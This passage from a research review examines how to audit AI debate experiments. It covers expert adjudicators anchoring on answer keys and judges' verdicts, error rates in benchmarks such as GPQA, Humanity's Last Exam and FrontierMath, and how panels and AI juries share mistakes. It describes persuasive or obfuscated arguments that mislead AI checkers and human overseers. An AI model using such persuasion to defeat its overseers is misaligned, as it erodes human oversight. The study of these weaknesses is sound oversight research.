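In Yeadon and colleagues' main experiment, eight AI models checked the solutions for errors, first without the reference answer and then with it. The researchers scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of clean solutions they passed. Guessing scores 50%. The models scored 63.7% without the answer and 79.6% when the prompt included the answer and said it was known to be correct.

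The extra information helped them catch wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped them check reasoning. The share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, though the margin of uncertainty includes no change. A checker who ignored the reasoning and flagged any solution whose answer differed from the key would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 clean ones, scoring 88.8% while missing all 24.

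The researchers then gave seven of the models 82 wrong solutions, each with its own wrong answer presented as the "known correct" one. The share of solutions that the models flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer supplied. In 177 cases, a model had earlier found the exact first error without help. With the false answer, the models passed the solution as free of errors in 98 of those cases.

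They also tried the reverse on 50 sound solutions, using as the key a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the labellers had found nothing wrong. Stronger models were no less susceptible to false keys. Claude Fable 5, the best of the group at checking without a key, flagged 83.3% of the wrong solutions without one and 19.2% when given a false key that matched their answers.

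We can infer little about human experts from the sizes of these effects. The prompt stated that the answer was correct, so it was reasonable for the models to trust it. A specialist who hears how a layperson ruled has much less reason to defer. An adjudicator who receives an answer key is closer to the models' situation, and may well search for errors in a sound argument that contradicts the key.

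Trials with doctors suggest that people are pulled in the same direction. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a randomised trial with 149 specialists who diagnose skin biopsies. Each examined the same 18 biopsies twice, at least a year apart. The second time, the researchers sometimes showed them another specialist's diagnosis that was more or less severe than their own earlier one. Seeing a more severe diagnosis made them 1.52 times as likely to raise their own, and seeing a milder one made them 1.38 times as likely to lower it. Specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all showed similar trends, and some participants moved away from a correct diagnosis. In a UCLA Health account of the trial, Elmore recommends hiding the first opinion from anyone who is supposed to give an independent one.

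The effect is smaller in routine screening. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms two readers had examined. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0% after seeing it. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Screening centres were not randomly assigned to hide or show the first reader's decision, and cancer detection rates were similar under both practices.

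Another study of skin biopsies, *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, found that second opinions improved accuracy about as much whether or not the reviewer knew the first diagnosis. This is consistent with the trial, because leaning towards an earlier opinion helps when that opinion is right, which can offset the harm when it is wrong. But an audit counts disagreements, and leaning towards the verdict distorts that count even if the experts are equally accurate overall. If seeing the verdict reduced disagreement as much as seeing an earlier opinion did in breast screening, adjudicators who would have rejected 30 verdicts out of 200 would reject only about 26.

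### What to show the adjudicator

The safest way to get an independent ruling is to have the expert answer the question without seeing the debate, so that neither the debaters nor the judge can influence the answer. But the expert then can't comment on the argument and misses any useful evidence the debaters found. An expert who reads an ambiguous question differently, as with the load cycles, may reject a verdict that was right on the debaters' reading. Answering from scratch is also slow. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, including time spent evaluating the AI's answer. At that pace, 200 rulings would take about 97 hours.

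An expert who reads the transcript without the verdict can assess both the answer and the argument without being influenced by the judge's decision. However, the expert also reads the same persuasion that may have fooled the judge. AI can mislead even doctors trained to use it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about invented cases, and those offered advice with planted errors reasoned worse. Hiding the verdict also works less well when one debater clearly dominates, because the expert can guess who won.

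Showing the expert both the transcript and the verdict is quickest, because the expert can go straight to the argument that won and any reasons the judge gave. It also best suits an auditor who wants to know *why* a judge went wrong. However, the expert's agreement is then no longer independent support for the verdict. The same problem affects experts who review a proposed ruling on the argument. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, two physicians corrected the same AI-proposed error labels and agreed on 84.7% of steps. Some of that agreement may have come from accepting the AI's suggestions.

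Even telling experts how often the answers are wrong might affect their rulings. Partway through their medical study, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the AI did badly on these questions. One clinician, who reviewed every question, agreed with the AI 69.1% of the time before the announcement and 57.6% of the time after it. The other clinicians' rates of agreement did not change. The questions were different after the announcement, so it may not explain the whole drop.

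An auditor can combine the procedures by revealing information in stages. Chu and colleagues had annotators judge the steps of each response before seeing its final answer, then judge whether the steps led to that answer, and only then see the answer key. On the same scale from chance to perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.73 on whether steps were sound and 0.99 on whether answers were correct, though they had the key when they judged the answers. Nearly a third of the responses still needed another person to settle a disagreement or inconsistency.

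For a debate, the expert could first answer the question without seeing the transcript, then read the transcript and rule on the argument, and finally see the verdict. The auditor should keep each ruling as the expert first gave it. When Yeadon and colleagues had AI checkers commit to a ruling and then showed them the true answer, the checkers flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer solutions with errors. They also withdrew some correct flags. If experts behave at all similarly, replacing their earlier rulings with a final one would lose some of the flaws they had found.

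### When the expert can't find the flaw

In staged rulings, the expert is sometimes confident that the verdict is wrong but can't find a fault in the winning argument. Barnes and Christiano give a reason to take the expert's answer seriously anyway. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write out, in reasonable time, an argument that makes a layperson 90% confident through steps the layperson can check.

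One reason is that experts have concepts that make their reasoning much shorter. A physicist can use buoyancy to solve the ice cube problem in a few lines, but someone arguing the case to a layperson has to establish each idea along the way. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of their physics problems in this form, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. If an argument needs 30 independent claims to be true and a layperson is 99% sure of each, the layperson should be only 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, sure of the conclusion. Reaching 90% would require about 99.65% confidence in every claim.

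The other reason is that experts often trust their concepts because of experience. Someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another will work, without being able to defend this in a debate. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a language model that may correctly predict which word is most likely to come next in a document but be unable to set out all the patterns behind the prediction. If another word is easier to defend, debate rewards the model for choosing it.

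An honest debater who knows an answer is wrong but cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument for it can lose, because the judge needs reasons. An expert does not have to persuade the judge, and can reject the verdict using knowledge that would not have helped in the debate. This favours having the expert rule on the answer when arguments are obfuscated. An expert who could rule only on the argument might read every step, find nothing wrong, and approve a false verdict.

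The drawback is that the auditor has to trust a ruling without a full explanation, and a mistaken hunch can feel as certain as real expertise. Some rulings can be backed up with a test instead. In *FindTheFlaws*, programmers who said that a program was wrong had to supply an input on which it failed. Such an input proves the answer wrong without showing where the argument broke down. When no such test exists, the auditor can still count the rejected verdict as a debate failure and record that the expert found no flaw in the argument, so that other specialists can examine the case.

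Nobody knows how often those specialists would do better. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown their obfuscated debates to other experts, though the idea of doing so got an enthusiastic reply in the comments on their post.

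## How often are experts wrong or divided on hard questions?

When an adjudicator rejects a verdict, the judge may have picked the wrong answer, but there are other possible explanations. The expert may have made a mistake. A physicist in a hurry might forget that floating ice already displaces its own weight of water, and so reject the correct verdict that the water level stays the same when the ice melts. The question or its answer key may also be faulty. If the ice cube puzzle didn't specify whether the glass held fresh or salt water, two answers would be defensible, because freshwater ice slightly raises the level of salt water when it melts. Or the field may not have settled the question. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, tried to check a question about the perceived corruption of political parties in Ethiopia in 2013, and found one published source that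 seemed to support the recorded answer and another that conflicted with it.

A plain disagreement rate mixes together these cases, which call for different treatment. A second look may correct an adjudicator's slip. No verdict on a faulty question is worth counting until someone repairs the question. On an unsettled matter, two competent experts can rule differently without either making a mistake, so an auditor who counts one of those rulings as a debate failure is blaming the judge for a dispute within the field. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in AI-written medical text, similarly distinguishes annotators who miss information, those who label something wrongly and those who really disagree.

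### Experts answering each other's questions

Paid specialists wrote the multiple-choice questions for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Google DeepMind's researchers used in their 2024 debate experiments. Other specialists in the same field then answered the questions, to measure how often experts agree with the answer key. According to a post on NYU's website by David Rein, GPQA's lead author, these experts gave the writer's answer 65% of the time across all the questions collected, so up to 35% of the questions might contain mistakes.

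Some of those mismatches were the experts' fault. The team read every response and found that in 25% of the mismatches the expert explicitly acknowledged or described a mistake. Counting these slips as agreement gives

65% + (25% × 35%) = 65% + 8.75% ≈ 74%

Nobody has classified the remaining 26% of cases by cause. Some are probably mistakes that the expert never noticed, since the questions are very hard and two people in the same subfield can know different things. The others are faulty questions or questions without a settled answer. The 74% could also be slightly too high, because an expert who reads a fluent explanation of the writer's answer may concede too easily.

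Most researchers use a filtered version of the set, called GPQA Diamond. It contains only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Some unsound questions may still pass this filter, because an expert can agree with the writer by accident, for example by choosing the same option for a different or mistaken reason. Rein therefore puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74%, the figure before filtering, and 100%. He guesses that accidental agreement is rare but calls this an intuition. The only way he can think of to measure it is to have the writers and the experts talk through each question together.

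A rough calculation supports his guess, if experts choose at random among the four options when a question is faulty. Suppose 26% of the original questions were faulty. Two experts would both match the writer's answer on one in 16 of these, or 1.6% of all questions. For experts to match the writer 65% of the time overall, they would have to match on about 79% of the sound questions. Both experts would then match on about 62% of the sound questions, or 46% of all questions. Only about 3% of the questions on which both experts matched the writer would therefore be faulty. The calculation fails if the writer and the experts share a misconception, because they would then reliably agree on a wrong answer.

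Several kinds of disagreement can also turn up in a single question. One GPQA question dealt with Kraus operators, which are mathematics from quantum computing. One expert who checked it admitted to a careless mistake and called the question good. A second expert objected to the wording because it referred to the Kraus operators of a state, and only quantum channels (processes that change states) have them. One of the formulas was also wrong. Yet a physicist later told Rein that the recorded answer could still be recognised as the right one from the mathematical conditions it had to satisfy. An adjudicator could reasonably have accepted that answer or thrown out the question.

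Auditors who lack experts tend to take such keys on trust. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method to search several benchmarks for wrong labels, based on which models get which questions right. To score their method, the researchers treated every GPQA Diamond key as correct, because non-experts can't reliably judge the subject matter. The method still flagged six of 165 GPQA questions as suspicious. Weaker models had answered these almost at random, while stronger ones had settled on the same plausible option, which was not the keyed one. The key could be wrong, or the question's writer could have invented a good decoy, as GPQA's writers were supposed to do.

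### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

The physics questions in the previous section's study of written solutions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers used a quicker kind of review. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Contributors first tried their questions on leading AI models, and only questions that the models failed went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the field. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts reached this stage. The reviewers scored them and suggested improvements, then worked with the organisers to approve the best. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

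FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, later checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers conflicted with published evidence. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

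Phan and colleagues replied with lower figures. In their audits, students from leading US universities worked through samples of 200 questions in full. When a student objected to an answer, the organisers and the question's author discussed the objection with the student until they all agreed. After a round of repairs, the second audit gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. A separate review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found a rate of about 18% in those subjects.

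Part of the gap comes from the choice of subjects, since 15.4% is an average over every field in the exam. A larger part comes from how many experts must object before a question is rejected. In the biology, chemistry and health review, the rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough. More than a quarter of the questions that somebody objected to therefore passed the fuller review. Phan and colleagues say that in several cases, confirming the answer depended on something one reviewer knew and the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. An audit with one adjudicator per verdict would have counted each of those objections as a debate failure.

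The standard of proof differed as well. FutureHouse compared the answers with published research, but some contributors had based their questions on their own laboratory experience, which may not be published. Other questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, so a reviewer may not find a paper that proves the answer marked correct, even if it is clearly the best option.

The 25% figure is just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%, so the one-dissenter rule could account for most of the difference. But 18% isn't necessarily more accurate. A question's author has a reason to defend it and knows more about it than anyone else in the discussion, so a consensus that includes the author may accept some bad answers. If an answer depends on unpublished experience, the author may be right, but an outside expert can't confirm it, and an auditor would have to count the case as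 unresolved.

### Errors that earlier reviewers missed

Some faulty answer keys have little to do with expert judgement. MMLU, a popular test of AI models from 2021, covers 57 subjects with questions that students gathered from free online sources. For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 questions in each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, the experts found fault with 57% of the questions they examined. Many of the wrong keys there were for easy questions, such as one asking for the description of a pandemic, so the researchers suspect that the mistakes happened when somebody extracted the questions from a textbook.

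The answer key for a question on formal logic marked (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* correct and *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C* wrong, though the two formulas mean the same thing. Questions about law and accounting assumed American rules without mentioning them. A specialist who reviews material like this is often correcting a copying error, so 6.49% is a poor estimate of how often specialists themselves are wrong.

FrontierMath is a better test, because mathematicians wrote it from scratch and a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released it in November 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged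 fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, published that June, gave a final count of errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12.

If 42% of the problems already had errors in 2024, and second reviewers found errors in only 5%, they caught about one faulty problem in eight. This comparison is rough because the set had grown by the time of the later review, which may also have counted smaller errors. Still, reading a solution and finding nothing wrong is a much weaker check than solving the problem independently.

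The research-level problems were faulty slightly less often than the easier ones. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the research-level tier (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the three lower tiers (43%). But it removed a larger share of the research-level problems outright, seven of the 50 compared with five of the 300.

Mathematicians in Leipzig had similar trouble with questions they wrote in spring 2026. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 contributors, who had to write out full solutions and could read one another's work. In several cases, contributors found a mistake while writing the solution, and they found more through discussion. An AI review after the workshop flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. The contributors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed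 three.

Later rounds of testing led the authors to correct four more answers. In three cases, the correct answer was the one that the model GPT-5.5 Pro had given. In the fourth, both the author and the model had been wrong, so a judge in a debate between their two answers would have had no correct verdict to reach.

Even well-refereed mathematics contains statements that are false if read literally. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates theorems from 50 papers in that leading journal into a language that a computer can check. After the researchers had reviewed the translations by hand, AI models audited them and found mistakes in 11. Seven other translations were correct, but the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. An adjudicator who read those theorems literally would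 reject them, although most mathematicians would supply the missing assumption without comment.

In physics, Yeadon and colleagues found faulty answer keys for 16 of the 99 exam questions they reviewed closely, and a larger audit suggests that this is not unusual. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave questions from six benchmarks to physicists who worked in the relevant subfield. The physicists first decided whether the question and its reference solution were sound and, if so, whether the model's answer was right. The table shows how many questions passed the first check and how the measured accuracy of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed.

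| Question set | Questions before | Questions kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The changes in accuracy have several causes. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the main cause was the scoring software, which often marked correct answers wrong because they were written in a different form from the key. For a problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered *P*/(3√6) and got no credit because the key gave the equal value √6*P*/18. On CritPt, the physicists reviewed only 56 of the 70 questions, and they had to derive their own reference solutions because the official ones were not available. The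 model scored 82.6% on those 56 questions before anyone repaired them, so most of the rise there came from the change in scoring.

The clearest evidence about faulty questions comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of questions written by specialists on the theory of solids and liquids. The physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and discarded one. Some repairs only spelled out a convention or added a missing boundary condition, but without that detail a competent solver could have reached a different answer. One weakness of the audit is that the physicists could see the model's response, and a strong model's derivation may be persuasive. The trials with doctors in the previous section suggest that seeing someone else's answer can influence an expert.

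### Where doctors divide

Some medical questions have a single right answer and others depend on judgement, and checks on the two kinds give very different results. Clinical scores are of the first kind, because a doctor works them out from a patient's records with a fixed formula. For *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians calculated 50 such scores to help settle disagreements about the benchmark's labels, which serve as its answer key. The original labels differed from the physicians' figures by 72.7% on average, compared with 20.1% for labels that the researchers had recomputed.

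Multiple-choice questions about diagnosis and treatment are less clear-cut. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 medical questions and a second reviewer, with instructions to defend the key, re-examined every objection. The sample included 445 questions on which four leading models had disagreed. Objections to 60 of these stood:

- 39 questions were ambiguous or otherwise flawed.
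- 15 had a second answer that was just as defensible as the key.
- 4 had a wrong key.
- 2 had a key that was out of date.

Only six of the 445 answer keys were plainly wrong or outdated, while nine times as many questions had no single best answer. The objections were stronger when the models agreed with one another and not with the key. On 94 questions, none of the twelve models in the study chose the key's answer, and at least eight chose the same other option. The objection stood for 59 of those questions. An AI made these rulings, and the researchers have released the questions so that clinicians can check them.

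Doctors disagree most on questions about values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether each possible choice in 50 clinical cases promoted a given value, violated it or did neither. On average, any two of them gave the same label 59% of the time. They matched the benchmark's own labels 70% of the time, even though they had all helped to write or approve the benchmark. Most disagreements were mild, with 83% between "neutral" and one of the other labels. In roughly 7% of all comparisons between physicians, one thought a choice promoted a value and the other thought it violated the same value. More care or time would not necessarily remove those differences, because they can arise without either physician overlooking anything.

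### What these rates mean for a debate audit

None of these percentages can be used directly as the adjudicators' error rate, but they show that expert error can be as large as the failure rate an auditor wants to measure. For example, experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of Humanity's Last Exam. If adjudicators rejected 15% of an AI judge's verdicts and were wrong about that often, every rejection could be their own mistake, and the judge might never have failed.

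One reason is the way the questions were chosen. Suppose contributors write 100 questions, five of which have wrong answer keys. AI models correctly answer 76 of the 95 with correct keys, and the organisers discard those 76 as too easy. The models' answers don't match any of the five wrong keys, so all five of those questions stay in. The final set has 24 questions, and the share with wrong keys has risen from 5% to 21% with no new errors. Humanity's Last Exam and the Leipzig set both filtered their questions this way, though Leipzig's rule was looser and kept questions that up to three of five models answered correctly.

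Auditors often select questions too. For four of the six physics sets, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical signals to flag suspicious questions, and human reviewers confirmed real flaws in up to 84% of these. That figure measures how well the signals work, not the share of all benchmark questions that are faulty. A debate auditor who samples verdicts at random should expect fewer bad questions than one who checks only cases where a stronger model disagrees with the judge.

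The experts' task also differs, because GPQA experts chose among four options and many debates offer only two. If an expert wrongly believes the answer is C and the debaters argue for A and B, the expert has to reconsider and may well choose correctly. If the wrong answer in the debate is picked at random from the three wrong options, it will match the expert's mistake only a third of the time. Error rates on four-option questions may therefore overstate how often experts would be wrong about two-option debates. They could also understate it, since a skilled debater would defend the wrong option that experts are most likely to choose.

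How often experts are wrong or divided also depends on how much time they have and what materials they are given. Rein suggests that GPQA's budget allowed for about 15 minutes of an expert's time per check, at almost $100 an hour. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam could stop after five minutes, while a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days. None of these experts had a debate to read, and a debate might help or mislead an adjudicator.

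A single disagreement rate combines two quantities that an auditor needs separately. The catch rate is the share of wrong verdicts that adjudicators mark as wrong, and the false-flag rate is the share of right verdicts that they mark as wrong. GPQA's 35% mismatch rate is closer to a false-flag rate, because it measures how often experts failed to reproduce a set of answers that were mostly right. FrontierMath's second reviewers may have found only one in eight of the faulty problems, which hints at the catch rate. An expert could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance by approving almost everything.

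Agreement between two adjudicators is easier to measure, but some of it happens by chance. The physicians who reviewed error labels for *MedPRMBench* agreed on 84.7% of steps, but two people assigning labels at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed on about half. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians scored 0.691.

Disagreement between experts sets a minimum for how often they are wrong. Suppose two adjudicators each rule on the same 200 verdicts and differ on 40. If every question has a definite right answer, exactly one adjudicator is mistaken each time they differ, so at least 40 of their 400 rulings, or 10%, are wrong. Their rulings set no useful maximum, because both could be wrong about any of the 160 verdicts on which they agree.

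## How far can panels, discussion and AI help improve expert rulings?

An auditor who doubts a single adjudicator can hire three and follow the majority. Suppose each expert is wrong about 10% of verdicts and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same verdict, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. The two extra experts remove almost three quarters of the error.

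But experts often learn the same things and so make the same mistakes. Suppose three hurried physicists have to say whether the sea rises when a floating iceberg melts. They might all forget that the sea is salty, apply the familiar rule for an ice cube in a glass of water, and wrongly say that the level stays the same. This is a shared error, a mistake that several people make on the same case for the same reason.

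Now suppose that all three experts are wrong together on 5% of verdicts and make independent mistakes on the rest. If each expert's total error rate is still 10%, each is wrong on about 5.3% of the remaining verdicts. The majority is then wrong on the shared 5% and on about another 0.8%, where at least two experts make independent mistakes, for a total of about 5.8%.

| Experts on the panel | Majority wrong if all mistakes are independent | Majority wrong if 5% of verdicts fool everyone |
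|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A larger panel makes experts more likely to outvote a colleague's private mistake. It doesn't correct shared mistakes, because each new expert makes them too. Shared mistakes also make unanimity much weaker evidence. If all mistakes are independent, three experts who agree are wrong about once in 730 cases. If all experts make the same mistake on 5% of verdicts, three who agree are wrong about once in 17 cases.

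Bringing in experts from different fields can improve a panel more than adding experts from the same field. Suppose the auditor keeps one of the original experts and replaces the other two with people from neighbouring fields. The new members are each wrong 15% of the time, but their mistakes are independent of the expert's and of each other's. The new panel's majority ruling is wrong 4.8% of the time, which is less often than the three specialists' majority ruling, even though its members are less accurate on average.

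### How much AI judges share their mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared error among nine AI models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli used a formula from survey sampling that converts a panel of *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

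*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 if their mistakes are unrelated to 1 if they always err together. For the nine models φ was 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *n* cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many similarly correlated judges join the panel. In the example with the three physicists, φ is 0.47, so they are equivalent to about 1.5 independent experts.

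The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included pairs that had divided the annotators. But the models were also equivalent to only two independent judges on another task, in which they picked the better of two responses and the correct answers were fixed. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

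*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) gives a somewhat higher figure for a different group of models. It estimates that ten AI judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that juries of small models gain almost nothing from voting. It tested every possible jury of three drawn from the five best of 16 small judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges share most of their mistakes. These judges were given the reference answer and only had to say whether a solution matched it, which is easier than ruling on a debate.

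People seem to share fewer mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, and the task needed no specialist training. Specialists who learned the subject from the same books might share more mistakes. An auditor can calculate φ for a panel of specialists only on cases with a known answer, because the formula uses their errors, which can't be identified from agreement alone.

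### Does discussion help?

Experts can also discuss their disagreements before the auditor counts their votes. Much of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers often have no error-free test for a disease and ask a panel to decide who has it. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) review this practice in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*.

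Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes. The specialists first graded separately, then discussed every photograph they differed on until they agreed. Working alone, each specialist found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the final agreed grades classed as moderate or worse. A majority vote of their separate grades found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

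Some of the disputes were over dust spots and lens marks that looked like tiny lesions. Others arose because the standard definitions were unclear in places, for example on the boundary between moderate and severe damage. The specialists settled many of these by agreeing on more precise definitions. Debate adjudicators could resolve some disputes over ambiguous questions in the same way.

However, the figures probably overstate the benefit of discussion, because the study treated the panel's own conclusion as the correct answer. If one forceful specialist talked the other two into a wrong grade, their original grades would be counted as the mistakes. The panel also never discussed photographs that all three had graded alike, so any error they shared at the start was counted as correct.

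Discussion can also produce agreement without much evidence that the agreed answer is right. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes a pilot in which three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected brain disease. Their average agreement rose from 52% to 94% after a meeting, while their average confidence stayed at about 85%.

Breast screening offers a better check on expert rulings, because later cancers reveal some of the mistakes. In Britain's NHS programme, two people read each mammogram and an arbitration panel reviews the case if needed (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). A 2026 study of 50,000 women replaced the second reader with an AI tool and had 22 specialists arbitrate 8,732 cases. According to the abstract in the Institut national du cancer's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*,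 the arbitrators rejected many of the tool's false alarms but also overruled it on some women who turned out to have cancer. Google, the company behind the tool, describes these cases as occasional in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*.

A lone objection can be informative even after a panel has rejected it. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* refers to two earlier studies of women whom a consensus meeting had cleared. These women developed cancer before their next screening more often than women whom both readers had cleared from the start. The meetings may still have been right to clear them, since recalling them all would have alarmed many healthy women. But an auditor who keeps only the panel's final ruling won't know which verdicts someone doubted.

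### Juries of lay people and AI models

Carro and colleagues tested voting and discussion directly on debates, using 507 lay people recruited online as judges. No domain expert had checked the answer key. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, groups were right 45.8% of the time before reading the debate and 65.3% afterwards. With plain majority voting, the figures were 43.1% and 62.5%.

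Most of that rise came from the debate. Individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading it, so plain voting added about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups in total, too few to tell gains of that size from luck. Voting also helps less when the judges are often wrong. The majority of three independent judges is right 66.7% of the time if each judge is right 61.3% of the time, and 97.2% of the time if each is right 90% of the time.

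Discussion did not help the lay judges. Groups of two to four talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Carro and colleagues also assembled juries of AI judges, prompting some judges with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. The results were more worrying, because outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In juries of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief gave up the wrong one 17.7% of the time. In juries of seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Requiring consensus made the juries less accurate.

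The pattern reversed in juries that mixed different models. In mixed juries of seven, outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and the wrong one 27.8% of the time. These juries also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the reversal. The prompts may also have made judges hold false beliefs more firmly than real people would. The human experiments did not show correct minorities giving way more often than incorrect ones, and neither set of experiments included specialists. Krause and colleagues' retina specialists, unlike the lay judges, knew enough to point out what a colleague had missed.

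The evidence favours having adjudicators rule separately and then discuss only the verdicts they disagree on, without having to reach agreement. The auditor can keep the rulings from before and after the discussion. If adjudicators often switch from right rulings to wrong ones on cases with a known answer, the auditor can go back to the original rulings.

### A worked procedure with an "uncertain" ruling

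*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage review of all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The review combined separate rulings, AI checks and a final decision.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged whether each question was well posed and its recorded answer correct. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times each. The researchers compared the models' answers with the recorded one, mainly to find questions that needed another look. If every model failed, the question might be hard or the recorded answer might be wrong. If the models all agreed, the researchers did not treat this as proof. In-house experts then made the decision, and they accepted a question only if they had positive reasons to think it was sound, not merely because they had found no fault.

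The second stage dealt with questions that looked repairable. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, AI models could suggest others, and in-house experts chose or combined the proposals. The results were:

- 668 questions accepted unchanged (27%)
- 1,143 questions repaired (46%)
- 689 questions left uncertain (28%)

The 46% includes repairs that changed only the written explanation, so it is not the share of wrong answer keys. Some repairs also involved judgement. One question asked how often a language model that checks another model's drafted words would accept them if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computers round numbers differently in drafting and checking. The experts changed it to always, as the theory implies. An engineer who had measured the rate might have defended the original answer.

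Questions went into the uncertain group when settling them would have required unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source or knowledge that the team didn't have, or when the experts still disagreed. For each question, the team recorded the reason and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Uncertainty was most common in physics, engineering and the humanities. Part of the reason in engineering and the humanities is that the repair stage was designed to cover only mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computer science.

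A debate auditor could also let adjudicators answer "uncertain". When published sources conflict, as they did on the question about corruption in Ethiopian political parties, a forced ruling is close to random. With "uncertain" as an option, the auditor can see which questions need another specialist.

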